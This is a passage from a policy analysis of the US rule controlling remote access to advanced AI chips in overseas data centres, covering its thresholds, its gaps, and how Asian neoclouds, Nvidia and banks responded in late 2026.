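It is harder to judge whether Nvidia's checks were weak. After reviewing Megaspeed, Nvidia said the company was headquartered in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia also said it had found no evidence of diversion. Even if that is correct, a company without Chinese shareholders can depend on Chinese money. Apex had paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing power in South-East Asia. A form that covers only shareholdings would miss that dependence, but questions about the source of the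 money and about pledged equipment could reveal it.

Megaspeed's formal owner is Swiftdata, a Singapore company. When reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found what appeared to be an interior design firm, whose co-founder denied knowing either company, according to The Business Times' *英伟达芯片审查风波中，阿里巴巴与Megaspeed的融资联系经由新马子公司被追踪*. Holding companies commonly have unstaffed registered addresses, so this proves nothing by itself, but it would justify asking who controls Swiftdata.

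Megaspeed announced on 12 November 2026 that it had hired a US law firm to lead a full count of its GPUs and an independent check of its export compliance. A count could show whether chips are missing from the data centres, but identifying who had rented the remaining chips would require Megaspeed's customer records and those of any customer that sublet them.

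## What the law requires of providers in late 2026

When Nscale began renting chips to ByteDance's subsidiary in 2025, US law did not plainly require a provider to find out who owned its customers. Since 19 November 2026, the remote access rule has meant that, in practice, most large data centres outside the United States that use American chips need to check. But the rule gets much of its effect from providers wanting to buy more chips, and a provider with too few customers may not want more.

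### How the law got here

The Commerce Department first tried to regulate cloud companies directly in January 2024, when it proposed requiring identification programmes and annual certificates. It appears never to have finalised the proposal.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control the chips instead. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for trusted destinations and small orders. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to National Law Review (2026), guidance from the same month advised exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 5,500 H100s and their cooling.

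The first binding duty to screen remote users applied to buyers in China. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for some chip sales there case by case instead of refusing them. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), the buyer must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. This means the buyer has to vet its own customers (Morgan Lewis, *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, 2026). The seller must also list in its application any remote users that are located in, or owned from, China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The duty has probably affected few companies so far. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but that none had shipped by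 then and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China.

Congress has considered giving BIS explicit power over rentals. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The act would let BIS license remote access to controlled chips and penalise violations, as it already does for exports (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). Two Republican and two Democratic senators are sponsoring a matching Senate bill. The act had not become law when the remote access rule came out, and the Senate does not appear to have passed it since. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

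Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, may pass first. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act includes provisions to keep Chinese AI firms from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues describe the revised version as a permanent ban on both selling the most advanced chips to China and renting them out remotely, while Eastland describes a ban on sales lasting at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act, in the same package, would require a way to track the location or inventory of exported chips. Tracking could reveal that a chip has left Malaysia for China, but it would not identify a Chinese company renting the chip in Malaysia.

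### What the remote access rule controls

The remote access rule is an interim final rule, so it takes effect before the public has commented on it. Comments close on 19 January 2027, and BIS may still change the rule. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

The main provision, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, controls chips and does not directly control the sale of computing time. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if the person knows that the chip is going to a data centre outside the United States that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The section also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology.

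BIS defines "transfer" broadly, so this export control also applies to chips already in place. Suppose a data centre in Norway buys 1,000 H100s to serve local universities and needs no licence. Two years later, it rents them all to a company in Shenzhen. The chips have not moved, but BIS counts a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer, so the operator needs a licence before the new rental starts. WilmerHale notes that the requirement applies to anyone who possesses the chips or is responsible for them, including an operator that had no part in importing them. Foreign data centres run by US companies get no exception. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) therefore describes section 744.24 as a control on data-centre operators, although it is formally a control on chips.

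BIS decides licence applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply. It can also notify an individual company that it needs a licence for particular goods or customers.

The separate licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who will use the chips. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments to BIS each month. A Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor therefore needs a licence for new chips even if all its tenants are Malaysian. An American-owned data centre there does not, but it still has to stay under the 12 million threshold or get a licence for its covered customers.

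### How the threshold works

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 times 16, or 15,832. At that rating, it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold of 12 million. National Law Review did the same calculation for newer hardware.

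| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

The threshold is low by the standards of AI training. Nscale's chips at Glomfjord total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. Even the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, though that limit applied to purchases, while the new threshold applies to access.

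Only access by covered companies counts toward the threshold. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can therefore rent 757 to Chinese tenants without a licence under section 744.24. A data centre with only 700 in total cannot exceed the threshold by itself. It is less clear how many chips to count for a covered customer who normally uses 100 but can draw on any of 5,000 in a shared pool. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up access.

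BIS counts networked sites together as "linked data centres", whether the connection is physical or digital. Suppose a provider rents 400 H100s to covered companies in Johor and another 400 on the Indonesian island of Batam. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, but if the sites are linked, the total of 12.7 million exceeds the licensing threshold and the provider needs a licence. If the provider ran them as separate systems, each site would stay below the threshold.

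### Who counts as a customer

The rule covers access through resellers, and in its introduction BIS extends this to customers from other countries that train models for a covered company or supply models to one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) concludes that providers will have to look more closely at their customers. For example, if a Singapore start-up with entirely Singaporean owners fine-tuned a model for a bank in Shanghai on 800 rented H100s, the provider might need a licence, though the start-up's ownership records would not show this.

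That reading could affect many ordinary businesses. Many AI companies sell to customers worldwide, and a provider can rarely see whom its tenants serve. It could ask each large tenant to declare any work for covered companies, but it would struggle to check the answers.

The rule exempts computing power that covered companies use only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks videos in a social media feed or products in an online shop. Using the exemption requires filing a report with BIS. The exemption does not apply to any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The software must be built and used only for recommendations, so a tenant that alternates between ranking videos and training a chatbot would not qualify.

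Providers may have trouble applying this exemption, since the monitoring tests described earlier did not try to distinguish recommenders from chatbots. A provider would have to rely on what the tenant tells it, and a provider with idle chips has an incentive to accept the tenant's claim.

### Two layers of customer checks

The rule requires chip sellers to find out how their buyers screen tenants. For example, a server maker selling 2,000 B300s to a data centre in Japan needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" that the data centre serves covered companies above the threshold, but BIS expects the seller to have evidence that it lacks such knowledge. The seller must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including ownership checks, and be able to give it to BIS.

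If the data centre refuses to answer, or cannot, BIS presumes that the seller has knowledge. The seller can then lawfully ship only if it first gets a licence or resolves the doubt. Not asking therefore doesn't protect the seller, as a company might hope it would under ordinary export rules. A data centre without ownership records will struggle to buy chips, even if none of its tenants is Chinese.

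Holland & Knight reads the words "or control" as requiring companies to consider control as well as ownership when they identify a parent company, so checking the shareholder register is not enough. BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", for example by moving a Chinese group's cloud business into a new Singapore company with different shareholders.

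The seller must also tell the buyer that BIS has to authorise any later change to a restricted use. National Law Review (2026) advises suppliers to consider whether their procedures would detect such a change after delivery. But a supplier has the most power over a data centre just before it ships the chips, and much less once the customer has paid for and installed them. The records could also be poor, and the rule does not appear to require an independent auditor to check them.

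### Tenants who were there before the rule

Many data centres already had Chinese tenants on 19 November. Those that were providing a "significant" amount of computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. An application still pending with BIS at that point would apparently not be enough.

The rule does not define "significant". A&O Shearman thinks it may be reasonable to expect it to mean more than 12 million TPP, and WilmerHale takes a similar view. WilmerHale also says BIS has not identified which prohibition the licence would lift. The rule treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer, but a rental that began in 2025 and continues on the same terms may involve no change. If so, it is not clear that the operator has made a transfer that needs a licence.

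Under the rule, operators who miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a provider that plans to buy next year's chips, because its supplier might no longer be able to sell to it, but a much weaker one to a provider that already has all the chips it wants.

Applying for a licence also carries a risk. An operator would have to describe its Chinese tenants to BIS, which now claims that some past rentals were already unlawful and could penalise the operator for them.

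### BIS's claim about past rentals

A separate provision, section 744.23(a)(3), dates from October 2023 and requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" that is a covered company. Many companies thought this covered only shipments to a Chinese firm's own data centre in, say, Thailand. BIS now writes that the provision "is not, and has never been limited" to such shipments. It says a seller also needed a licence if the covered company was the real purchaser, directly or indirectly, or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre. A primary user is one that uses more than half of the total computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

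This test and the new threshold can give different results. Suppose a Chinese company rents 300 of the 400 H100s in a small data centre. Its 4.7 million TPP is well below the new threshold of 12 million, but it has 75 per cent of the computing power, so on BIS's reading the original shipment may have needed a licence. If it instead rents 1,000 H100s in a data centre of 10,000, it has 15.8 million TPP but only 10 per cent of the computing power, so the new provision would apply and the old one probably would not. A provider that wants to be safe therefore has to track both its covered customers' combined TPP and their share of each site.

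The objection is that BIS had told companies that computing services fell outside its rules, because a provider ships nothing to the user. Wise wrote in January 2026 that cloud companies had based their compliance on that understanding for nearly twenty years. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. The House had described the bill as an expansion of the agency's powers.

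Guidance that BIS issued in May 2026 adds to the confusion. BIS said the licence requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent was still in force, because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule and the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners. But BIS also told "bona fide" data-centre operators that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using their chips. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS had not defined the term. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) called the allowance a temporary reprieve and suggested that the guidance's reference to self-disclosure might signal tougher enforcement.

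BIS could plausibly reply that its old advice was about the service of providing computing power, while the 2023 provision was about shipping chips. A server maker that sent chips to Malaysia because a Chinese company had ordered and paid for them arguably did export them for that company. This argument is more convincing where the Chinese company arranged the purchase than where it only later became the largest tenant. An exporter also needs to know the facts when it ships the chips, and a seller in 2024 could hardly have known that a tenant would take more than half of a building in 2026.

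The dispute matters for screening even if BIS never prosecutes anyone over it. A provider that traces its old customers' owners now might find evidence that it should report, so one with no Chinese tenants left may prefer not to look. BIS could reduce this reluctance by promising not to penalise operators that relied on its old advice and come forward before a set date.

### What the rule leaves out

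Section 744.24 does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. According to National Law Review, a "transfer" under the regulations takes place within a foreign country, so renting out a chip in Texas is not a transfer. A covered company that is on no sanctions or export list could therefore apparently rent the same chips in Texas that the rule stops it from renting in Johor. A provider might screen customers carefully at its Norwegian site and hardly at all at its American one. The 2024 proposal would have required US providers to identify such customers. Eastland describes the AI Overwatch Act as aimed at overseas data centres, so that act may not close the gap.

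A second gap is that each provider counts only its own covered customers toward the threshold. A covered company can rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers, for a total of 3,500 H100s or about 55 million TPP, and each provider can stay within section 744.24. Five separate clusters are much less useful than one for training a single large model, but they are adequate for many smaller training jobs and for serving finished models. The rule therefore does little to limit small customers, though each provider still has to know which of them are covered, unless its site is too small to reach the threshold.

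Most other customers that might warrant oversight have no connection with an embargoed country. The remote access rule does not require a provider to notice a French company training an exceptionally large model, or a criminal in Brazil using rented chips to run scams. A provider can fully comply and still know almost nothing about what its largest customer is building. The rule also does not require providers to report large training runs to the government, as the Egan and Heim scheme would have done in some cases.

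### Objections and replies

Holland & Knight describes the rule as a significant new compliance burden on companies throughout the supply chain. The burden is heavier for providers with many small customers. A provider that rents 758 H100s to one tenant at $2.65 an hour each takes in about $17.6 million a year and can afford a lawyer to study that tenant. If it rents the same chips by the hour to 500 customers, tracing the owners of each could cost more than some of them pay. Providers could limit the work by screening small customers with software and capping how many chips an unverified account can use. Screening puts a provider at a disadvantage only against competitors who ignore the rule.

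A second objection is that customers will turn to foreign suppliers. A former congressman makes this case in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), a column against attaching the chip bills to the defence bill. In 1998 Congress placed communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts. He argues that buyers could abandon American chips in the same way. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

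His argument concerns limits on selling chips and applies less directly to screening. A Singaporean provider that uses Nvidia chips has the same duties as an American provider in Singapore, so a Chinese tenant cannot escape the rule by moving from one to the other. The tenant could move to a provider with Chinese chips, and every restriction makes that more attractive. However, Huawei's figures are for China, where companies could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips. They show that buyers without access to the leading product turn to a local one, but not that data centres elsewhere will give up Nvidia chips to avoid asking tenants about their owners.

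The rule also raises privacy concerns because it can make a data centre share what it knows about its tenants with its chip supplier. A start-up may not want that supplier to learn who its investors are, especially if the supplier also invests in competing AI companies, as Nvidia does. The data centre might be able to report the results of its checks without naming every tenant. An independent auditor could also confirm the results, though a nervous supplier would probably still ask for the details. Ownership checks do not require reading a tenant's code or data. The rule on indirect access is more intrusive because a provider has to ask its tenants what they build and for whom.

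The last objection is that BIS may lack the authority for part of the rule. WilmerHale reads it as an attempt to regulate a service that foreign companies provide, which Congress has not clearly authorised. BIS also stated, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule and that the Treasury helped write it, which WilmerHale sees as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS can answer that it has long controlled how foreign buyers use American goods after export, and that the rule does the same for chips. That answer is stronger for a new sale than for an existing rental that continues unchanged. The Remote Access Security Act would largely settle the question if it passed.

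### Providers that need no new chips

A provider with half its chips idle is unlikely to order more, so it has less to fear from the most effective part of the rule, the seller's power to withhold a delivery.

| Duty | What triggers it | Effect on a provider that is not buying |
|---|---|---|
| Give the chip seller evidence of customer checks | A new purchase of advanced chips | None until it buys again |
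| Get a licence before renting above the threshold to covered companies | A change in how existing chips are used | Applies in full, but nobody routinely checks |
| Get a licence to keep earlier covered tenants | Rentals that began before the rule | Applies on paper, but the stated penalty is future export restrictions |
| Report use of the recommender exemption | Relying on the exemption | Applies |
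| Avoid parties on US sanctions lists | Any dealing that US sanctions cover | Applies regardless of chip purchases |

The second duty matters most to a provider with idle chips, though it is the same for a growing one. A provider that knowingly rents chips to covered tenants above the threshold breaks US export law, wherever it is based, and ignoring obvious signs would not protect it. The presumption about missing answers, however, is written for chip sales. A seller that gets no answer from a data centre is presumed to know the facts that would make the sale illegal. It is less clear that this applies to a data centre that gets no answer from a tenant.

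A provider that no longer wants new chips also has less to lose by accepting a doubtful customer. Suppose the company that wants 300 H100s would take a provider over the threshold, and that $20 million of the provider's possible $50 million loss is the value of future chip deliveries. A provider that plans no more purchases could lose only $30 million. If it has a one-in-five chance of finding another tenant, the chance of detection needed to deter it from accepting the company rises from about 10 to about 16 per cent.

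But few providers can do without suppliers for long. Chips fail, and a replacement chip sent from abroad is also an export, so the supplier may have to ask the same questions about a repair as about a new order. The rule also covers software and technology associated with the chips. BIS can put a provider on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed. A provider that expects to be in business in three years will probably want to replace its H100s by then, and will need customer records that a supplier can accept.

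The rule is hardest to enforce against a foreign provider that is close to bankruptcy, owns enough working chips and has no assets in the United States. Any fine would be hard to collect, and a ban on future purchases would not deter the provider if it expected to close. BIS would need another way to find out who its customers are, such as a tip from an employee or help from the government of the country where the data centre is located.

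## How Asian data centres, Nvidia and the banks responded to losing Chinese customers

In November 2026 the remote access rule cut data centres in one region off from a large group of buyers. This is the closest there has been to a real test of how providers behave when customers are scarce, but other things changed in the same weeks. The penalties for serving Chinese companies rose. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after revelations about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and returned eleven days later to face questions from Congress. Banks, journalists and US officials began examining the region's data centres. A provider in Johor was therefore less likely to find another tenant, but also more likely to be caught breaking the rules, and would lose more if it was. Even if providers screened customers carefully that month, they might not do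 so in an ordinary slump, when fewer people would be watching.

### How much demand disappeared

SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese firms use about 300 megawatts of AI computing capacity through neoclouds in four Asian countries, Stocktwits reports. That would power about 165,000 H100s, more than 200 times the number that triggers the licence requirement. The estimate covers only present use, so it excludes capacity that Chinese companies had planned to rent, such as the roughly 100,000 chips in Tencent's abandoned deal with Oracle. Still, 300 megawatts is less than 4 per cent of the 8 gigawatts that Nvidia's neocloud partners were on track to have by the end of 2026.

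Rents fell slightly. Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that tracks more than 200 data-centre companies, put the rent for a B300 at $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November. A year earlier it was $4.55, so an operator that replaced a Chinese tenant could still charge 58 per cent more than in late 2025.

Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, told Bloomberg that neoclouds in the region with Chinese customers had excess capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US", according to The Business Times. He did not name the sellers or the buyers. His company is building an exchange for computing capacity, which should attract more users when many firms have capacity to sell. He said B300 prices had begun to fall in October, before BIS announced the rule. Nvidia's new limit on Chinese business and SpaceX's price cuts may also explain part of the fall in November.

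Some owners tried to sell their chips. *Thousands of Nvidia B300s reportedly go up for sale* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that sellers had floated deals for thousands of B300s since the announcement. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge directly to the rule and said one seller had given it as the reason. A Goldman Sachs note reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026) describes a "temporary chip glut" that includes chips already in use. Mint found no confirmed buyers for the surplus.

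Other evidence suggests that buyers will come forward. *Asian data centres look to US buyers as US chip rules bite* (Stan, 2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that new orders for B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. A company that needs chips sooner has good reason to take those another customer has given up. Tan Teck Long, chief executive of the Singaporean bank OCBC, expects another customer to take any data centre that a tenant vacates, according to *US chip restrictions could slow AI financing* (The Business Times).

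But analysts at CreditSights, a credit research firm, doubt that US hyperscalers will move much of their AI computing to South-East Asia, according to the same article. One Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US". Selling the chips locally is also hard. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the new licence requirement covers transfers within the five listed countries as well as shipments to them. A Malaysian operator could therefore need a licence to sell its surplus to a Malaysian rival, though usually not to an American-owned one.

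The credit rating agency Fitch expects affected neoclouds to rent their capacity to other customers at a discount or to offer less advanced services, according to The Free Press Journal's *US AI Chip Curbs Cloud Asia-Pacific Data Centre Boom*. Fitch considers heavily indebted firms with many Chinese customers most at risk. Long contracts initially protect landlords that supply only the building, power and cooling. A neocloud with a loan payment due next month therefore has much more reason than its landlord to accept a questionable customer.

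### What excluded buyers will pay

B300s became more expensive in China. US rules ban direct sales of the chip there, so most B300 servers arrive through smugglers, who buy them legally elsewhere. Three resellers told the South China Morning Post that a server with eight B300s had been selling for about 22 million yuan ($3 million) for several weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026). Similar servers were listed at $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, gives a top price of $3.4 million and a markup of five to six times.

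Most of the increase came before the remote access rule. Reuters attributed the early part to tighter enforcement against smuggling, the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and strong demand from Chinese AI companies, according to The Next Web (2026). The price in Shenzhen had reached 17 million yuan by 10 October, more than five weeks before BIS announced the rule, according to *倒卖B300* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志.

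| Date | Price quoted in China for a server with eight B300s | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan | The Next Web, from Reuters |
| April 2026 | 5.5 to 7 million yuan | 财经杂志 |
| June 2026 | more than 8 million yuan | Freedom Bunker, from the Financial Times |
| September 2026 | more than 15 million yuan | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October 2026 | at least 17 million yuan | 财经杂志 |
| Late November 2026 | about 22 million yuan | Freedom Bunker, from the South China Morning Post |

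These are asking prices, and many of the people who quote them have nothing to sell. 财经杂志 follows a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August to find the owner of some B300s. The forty or fifty people he met outside the hotel where the owner was supposedly staying were all middlemen too, and two months later he had not closed a deal. The magazine adds that owners find middlemen useful because each one puts another layer between the owner and the risk. Owners who rent out chips could use resellers for the same reason.

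Rents in China are a better sign of the rule's effect. One reseller said B300 rents there had risen nearly 10 per cent since mid-November while falling elsewhere.

The price of a smuggled server also gives a rough idea of what a Chinese company might pay to rent one abroad. A buyer who pays $3 million for eight chips and runs them constantly for four years spends about $10.70 per chip-hour before electricity, 49 per cent more than Liquid Compute's index. Over five years the figure falls to $8.56, or 19 per cent more. The buyer can resell the chips afterwards, so the true premium could be smaller. A source told CNBC that, before the rule, someone had proposed that Moonshot pay 30 to 50 per cent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

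A 50 per cent premium is therefore plausible for B300s, although H100 prices did not support one. Suppose a provider has 300 idle B300s, saves 50 cents an hour on each chip while it is idle, and has a one-in-five chance of finding another tenant at $7.19 an hour per chip. A covered company offers 50 per cent more. The provider would need a licence to accept, because the chips total about 16 million TPP. If it accepted without one, it would gain about $23.5 million over the year. If it would lose $50 million when caught, a 47 per cent chance of detection would be needed to deter it, compared with 17 per cent in the same case for H100s. Even with a waiting list, the provider would gain $9.4 million, and a 19 per cent chance of detection would be needed to deter it.

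Operators may be even more tempted to sell their servers into China. Eight B300s rent for about $504,000 a year at the index price, so selling a server for $3 million would bring in about six years' rent at once, minus the smugglers' cut. A trader quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* expected the grey market to run out of servers within two or three months. If so, the grey-market price could rise again just as operators in the region reach the deadline for losing their Chinese tenants.

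### Nvidia and the companies that sell its chips

Nvidia began tightening its conditions before the government did. Tom's Hardware reported on 9 November that Nvidia's sales and regional teams had verbally passed on its 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese business, which applied worldwide but exempted existing deals. Unlike BIS's test for a primary user, the quota seems to apply to a provider's whole business, so a provider could fill one site with Chinese tenants and still comply if it had enough other customers elsewhere. The quota is also far looser than the remote access rule. A provider with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies under the quota, but only 757 without a licence under the rule.

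Companies that sell Nvidia's chips then went further than either. They told neoclouds that they would supply no GPUs if any of the resulting capacity was rented to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report that relies on two unnamed people and is summarised in The Next Web's *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026). Such a ban is simple to state, and sellers can apply it without adding up TPP. But it discourages honest reporting. A provider that finds a small tenant has a Chinese parent could lose its next delivery, even though the law allows the rental, so it might prefer not to check who owns its tenants.

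Nvidia also now requires neoclouds to list their customers and how much capacity each needs before it allocates chips, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, which relays a report in The Information. A list could expose a customer whose order is implausibly large for its size, but it would not distinguish a front company with a plausible order from any other customer, and it might omit a reseller's users. Nvidia has not published the requirement, so outsiders cannot tell how it verifies the lists.

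On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, a tool that reports where its chips are. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server collects readings from the chips and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the program can also prove cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. It works on older H100s, but without that proof. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*.

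TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but has not disclosed penalties for operators that fail to comply. Nvidia has not given a start date either. If the tool works, it should make selling a server in Malaysia to Shenzhen much riskier, but like the tracking in the Chip Security Act, it would not show that someone in Shenzhen was renting the server. The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, as saying on 1 December that knowing where a chip is "answers only half the question".

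The harshest measure reportedly affected every provider in the region, whoever its customers were. Dell, Supermicro and other server makers told customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia had forbidden them to ship their orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. Singapore's deputy prime minister said his government had not confirmed a halt, and nobody knows how long it might last. A general halt gives providers little reason to screen well, since careful ones lose their deliveries too. They would have more reason if Nvidia resumed shipments first to providers with good ownership records.

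### Banks and landlords

Citigroup, Standard Chartered, DBS, OCBC and United Overseas Bank (UOB) have been asking data-centre clients to say who uses their chips and to provide proof that they comply with the new rules, NDTV Profit reports, citing people familiar with the reviews. The banks pay particular attention to neoclouds. Standard Chartered and banks operating in Singapore are also keeping the city's financial regulator informed, so it may learn things that providers would not have volunteered. The Malaysian bank Maybank told The Business Times only that it was too early to judge the full impact.

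Loans that borrowers had not yet drawn were the easiest to stop. Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud platform, signed a facility of up to $3.1 billion in September to buy Nvidia hardware. Lenders including Citigroup, ING, Natixis and UOB now want to know whether the chips can legally be shipped to Indonesia and rented out from there. The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reports that their attempt to bring in other lenders has stalled and that Zankore has not drawn any money. Freedom Bunker reports that one bank declined to join a $372 million loan for Digital Halo, whose Malaysian data centre serves Alibaba. At least one private fund declined to join a $300 million loan to GMI Cloud for a site in Thailand meant for Tencent.

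A partner at the law firm Reed Smith told The Business Times that lenders may also require a US licence before a borrower can draw money for chips. This condition is easier to check than a promise to screen carefully, because a borrower either has the licence or doesn't. But it covers only rentals that need a licence. BIS would assess the tenants named in the application, so a borrower that didn't know about a hidden Chinese tenant, or didn't mention it, could still get its loan.

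A bank that asks a borrower about its customers can learn only what the borrower is able to tell it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that providers' existing contracts may not entitle them to the information they now need about their customers' customers. A neocloud that rents to a reseller might truthfully tell its bank that it has no right to know who the users are. A stricter bank could insist that the neocloud renegotiate the contract, but the reseller might then rent elsewhere.

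Data-centre operators have started to remove tenants. DayOne, a Singaporean data-centre company, told its lenders it would end its contracts with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, within 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*. Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts of capacity, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Bridge Data Centres had already removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February, after the US government began investigating the company.

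DayOne gave up a large tenant, Speedmatrix, just as the region was losing customers. It didn't need to screen the tenant to find the problem, because the US government had put Speedmatrix on a public blacklist. DayOne also wants to list its shares in the United States, so keeping the tenant could have cost it far more than the rent. The case shows that a landlord will drop a publicly blacklisted customer even when buyers are scarce, but not whether a small neocloud would investigate a tenant whose owner it has never heard of.

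There appear to have been no reports by early December of a provider in the region loosening its checks or taking back a Chinese tenant through a reseller. This is encouraging but weak evidence that providers kept up their checks, since the rule was only a few weeks old and many were still trying to get licences. Loosened checks are also harder for journalists to discover than frozen loans or halted shipments, which they hear about from bankers and suppliers, because a manager who stops asking about ownership is unlikely to tell anyone.

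### Would suppliers and lenders stay strict in a glut?

Refusing a doubtful neocloud costs Nvidia little when chips are scarce. Suppose a neocloud orders 250 servers, each with eight B300s, at $550,000 apiece. If other buyers are waiting, Nvidia can refuse the order, sell the chips to one of them, and lose almost none of the $137.5 million. In a glut there might be no other buyer. Nvidia would then face the same choice as a provider with idle chips, and the more it needed the sale, the more tempted it would be to accept a vague customer list.

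Nvidia's threat to withhold chips would also be less effective, and a provider that did need more could buy them second-hand. The B300s that appeared for sale in November came from owners who wanted to get rid of them. These owners have the same legal duties as other sellers, but an owner selling surplus chips once has less reason than Nvidia to protect a long-term reputation.

Server sellers might weaken their screening sooner, because they compete with one another. When chips are scarce, a seller that asks about a neocloud's customers can expect an answer. When every seller has stock, the neocloud can buy from whichever asks least, just as New York drivers could choose a lenient garage. The remote access rule limits this, since BIS presumes that a seller knows of a prohibited use if a data centre doesn't answer its questions, but sellers could still compete by accepting poor answers.

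However, scarcity did not make Nvidia strict in the past. Megaspeed began buying its chips in 2023, during a GPU shortage. The main change in 2026 seems to have been political. Nvidia faces several US investigations, and Huang testified to a Senate committee on 3 December. Outlook India notes that Nvidia had raised concerns about the Remote Access Security Act, but at the end of November the company said it would support legislation authorising the new restrictions. If Nvidia is strict because of pressure from Washington, it could stay strict in a glut for as long as that pressure lasts. NDTV Profit reports that some bankers wonder whether the United States might later ease its restrictions.

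A lender that hasn't yet paid out a loan loses little by waiting, but once it has paid, it may need the borrower's tenant as much as the borrower does.

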